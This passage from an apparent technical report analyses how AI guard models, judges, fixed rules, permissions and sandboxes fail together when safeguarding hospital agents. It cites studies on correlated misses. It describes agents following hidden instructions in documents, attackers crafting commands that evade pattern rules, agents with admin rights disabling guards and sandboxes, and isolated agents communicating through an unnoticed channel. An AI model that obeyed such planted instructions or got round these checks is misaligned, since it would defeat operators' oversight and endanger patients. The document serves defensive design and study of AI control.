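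This measure doesn't transfer directly to guards. A guard that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" has only one possible wrong answer for each item, so two guards that are both wrong about an item always agree. The operator needs to know how often both are wrong about the same item.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to that question. It shows how much more often two models agree than they would by chance, given their accuracy. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If guards follow the same trend, upgrading both guards in a pair would reduce each one's misses but make the remaining misses overlap more.

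Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A guard that resembles its agent might therefore overlook the agent's mistakes. The researchers showed only a correlation, because nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

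Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The items were language puzzles, and people also disagreed about some of them, so the correlation between guards could be quite different.

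The results also depend on how the operator combines the guards' verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If a system blocks an item when any guard flags it, it can catch harmful items that a majority vote would miss. But it also blocks every harmless item that any guard wrongly flags.

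### Shared errors in guards

Three guards from different developers can all be weak at the same task. *HINTBench* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma on agents that went wrong without any attack. Each guard caught between 0.25% and 10.5% of the unsafe trajectories. Even if no two guards caught the same trajectory, the three together would have caught less than a third.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how seven safeguards around a chat model, including a guard model, two probes and several filters, failed under attack. The safeguards did not fail independently. Estimates made by testing each layer separately and combining the results were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to judge. But no two safeguards' failures overlapped clearly more than the failures in two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Much of the overlap may therefore have occurred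 because some harmful requests were easier to get answered, whatever the safeguards were.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the most relevant test for agents. Yang collected 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, of which 560 should be blocked. Four general models, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, judged the actions. A fifth checker used no model and instead compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns, such as the form of a command that deletes a disk.

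| Pair | Missed alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two-layer formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two Claude judges' misses. The rules missed more than either judge, but pairing one judge with the rules left only a quarter as many misses as pairing the two judges.

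Yang found no clear correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but seven joint misses are too few to rule out a moderate one. The results were less encouraging on 558 snippets from another team's collection of risky code, where the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's was about halfway between the overlap expected if they were independent and the maximum possible.

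The result also depends on what counts as a miss. Each judge could send an action to a human for review instead of blocking or allowing it, and GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a reviewer would have stopped all 47, and 9.8% if nobody reviewed them. The second figure is the relevant one for operators who run agents overnight with no reviewer.

### Choosing a second layer

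A second guard from another vendor seems to help only a little. Yang expressed each pair's value as the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of harmful actions:

layers = ln(share missed by both) / ln(typical miss rate),

where the typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the two layers' rates. Two independent layers score 2. Pairs of Claude judges scored 1.2 to 1.3, and pairs that combined a DeepSeek model with a judge from another vendor scored 1.3 to 1.4. For two judges that each miss 10%, moving from 1.3 to 1.4 would reduce their joint misses from 5% to 4%, still far from the 1% for independent judges. Pairs of rules and a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1.

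A second guard that reads different information could help more, at least against a misleading document. If the guard on the email tool reads the doctor's request and the proposed email but never the referral letter, the letter can't mislead it directly. But that guard can't check facts that appear only in the letter. None of these studies measured how much separate inputs reduce the correlation between two guards' failures.

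The best evidence supports adding a different kind of check. When Yang grouped the judges in threes and counted sending an action for review as a miss, the rules caught 17 to 28 actions that all three judges had missed, depending on the group. A fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, caught two or three actions that all three judges had missed.

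Improving one layer's score may not improve the system as a whole. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every group of three judges already caught the actions that the rules newly caught.

An operator therefore needs to run both layers on the same harmful items and count how many items both miss. When each layer misses 10% of 300 items, both would miss about three of the same items if their misses were independent, and about 16 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. A modest test can detect a difference that large.

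### Safeguards that don't judge harm

Some safeguards limit what an agent can do without deciding whether an action is harmful. Persuasive wording has no effect on them because they don't interpret it. The hospital could use four kinds, each for a harm that the guard has wrongly passed:

| Harm that the guard missed | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to email a chart to an outsider | Narrow permissions: no agent can send outside email | Leaks through any channel the agent may use |
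| A script written by an agent tries to upload records | Sandbox: a closed-off environment without network access | Damage to files inside the sandbox |
| An agent enters ten times the right dose | Fixed rule: the software rejects doses above a limit | Wrong doses below the limit |
| An agent deletes a drug that the patient still takes | Reversible action: the chart keeps every earlier version | Harm done before anyone notices |

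Permissions are narrowest when they are granted per task instead of per agent. The records agent needs to write to one patient's chart for a few minutes, so the hospital can give it a credential that works only for that chart and then expires. If the agent later follows a hidden instruction to change another patient's chart, the chart system rejects the change.

Researchers have built more elaborate versions of these limits. According to Yang, Progent sets fixed privileges for tool names and arguments, and CaMeL runs the agent's plan as restricted code and checks what each tool call may do. FIDES labels data by its source and keeps the label attached wherever the data goes, a method called taint tracking. The hospital could use these labels to block any message to an address that came from a scanned letter, even if an agent had first copied the address into a summary.

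Yang found no measurements of whether these systems miss the same attacks as guards do. Yang's own evidence covers only pattern matching, and permissions may behave differently because they block everything that nobody has allowed, whereas a pattern has to match something about the bad action. This is a good reason to expect permissions to fail independently of a guard's misjudgements, but it isn't experimental evidence.

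### Two tests of checks before tool calls

Some checks that developers describe as rule-based rely on a model. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 office tasks, such as booking a meeting or looking up an order. Some tasks included faulty data or hidden instructions. The researchers then added three checks that ran before each tool call: one for wrong or missing arguments, one for skipped steps and one for needless calls. They call the checks "rule-based", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran all three.

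With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks fixed 30 of the 151 tasks that had failed without them (19.9%). They wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 tasks that had succeeded (0.5%). When a check failed, the agent received an explanation and could retry twice, which probably accounts for many of the repairs.

These results show that checking calls can make an agent more reliable, but they provide little evidence about harm. The most common failure was a missing step, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. The grading also wasn't independent of the checks, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write the tasks, ran the checks and marked the results. If it made the same mistake in checking and marking, a wrong correction would have counted as a success. However, its marks matched human marks in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

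Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared checks on what an agent writes with checks on what it is about to do. They ran 400 scenarios with four models under each of four conditions. The table shows how often an agent made an unsafe tool call:

| Check | All four models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| The agent's text only | 8.1% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
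| The tool call, before it runs | 7.7% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| The tool call, with a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Across all four models, the difference between checking text and checking calls was about six runs in 1,600, which could easily be chance (p = 0.744). But checking the text worked better for Claude, which tended not to make a tool call when it had refused in words, while checking the call worked better for Gemini.

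That contrast suggests the two checks catch different things, so using both might help. Verma and colleagues didn't test them together, so nobody knows how far their misses overlap. Models make both kinds of judgement here too, so the two checks could fail together. Even the best arrangement failed to remove about two thirds of the unsafe calls, and for system administration it only cut the rate from 21.5% to 16.5%.

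### What rules and permissions can't do

Somebody has to write fixed rules and keep them up to date. In Yang's test, the rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections the developers had used to tune or patch them. They missed 53% in a third collection, which covered cloud accounts and other areas the rules didn't target. If a hospital added a new tool, its rules would probably miss most misuse of that tool until it wrote new ones. A permission system that denies by default would block the tool until somebody allowed it.

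Yang's tests also did not include an attacker who adapted to the rules. Someone who knows the patterns can write a harmful command that matches none of them, and a determined attacker can look for actions that pass both the rules and the judge. The low joint miss rate for the two therefore applies better to accidents and ordinary attacks than to determined attackers.

Rules can't take the context of a piece of text into account. Park and colleagues give the example of a string that looks like a secret key, which could be a live key or a made-up placeholder in a tutorial. Only the surrounding text shows which it is. Blocking every such string stops harmless work, but allowing known placeholders may let a real key through.

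They also cannot judge intent, such as whether the doctor asked for a deletion that the records agent is allowed to make. An operator could write a rule that requires the word "delete" in the doctor's request, but doctors might write "stop", "discontinue" or "take her off warfarin". Writing a rule that covers every phrasing would amount to building another language model.

These safeguards can also fail from the same cause as the guard, even though they don't share its blind spots. If an agent has administrator rights on the machine that runs both the guard and the sandbox, it could disable both with one command. A badly edited configuration file might do the same. The hospital can reduce this risk by enforcing permissions in the chart system itself, on a separate machine and under separate credentials.

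A sandbox can also have openings that its operator doesn't know about, like the message board that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used before the Hugging Face break-in. Operators have to test a sandbox from the inside, for example by running a script that tries to reach the internet, other agents and off-limits files.

### The guard's position behind firm limits

A safeguard that limits an agent's power changes the cost of a miss, not the guard's miss rate. Suppose a guard misses 10 of 100 harmful actions. A second guard that also misses 10%, with the correlation of 0.43 seen in Yang's Claude judges, would leave about five. Now suppose that the hospital narrows its agents' permissions instead, and that six of the 10 missed actions need access the agents no longer have. If staff can detect and undo three of the other four in time, one action causes lasting harm. (The figures for permissions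 and reversals are invented, and a hospital whose agents need broad access would gain less.)

The hospital can trace the same effect one harm at a time. If no agent can send outside email, the guard is no longer the last line of defence against the instruction in the referral letter. If an agent deletes a drug from a patient's chart, staff can restore the entry from the chart's history, but only if a nurse or pharmacist notices before the patient misses a dose. Preventing that harm depends on both the guard and that person, so the guard's misses still matter.

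Some of the remaining harms are ones that an agent has permission to cause and nobody can undo. If the assistant shows one patient's HIV result to a doctor who is treating another, the doctor will still know the result after the chart is restored. The hospital can reduce these cases by letting the retrieval agent open only the chart of the patient in question. In the cases that are left, the guard is still the last line of defence unless a person checks the action first, which is practical only if there are few such cases.
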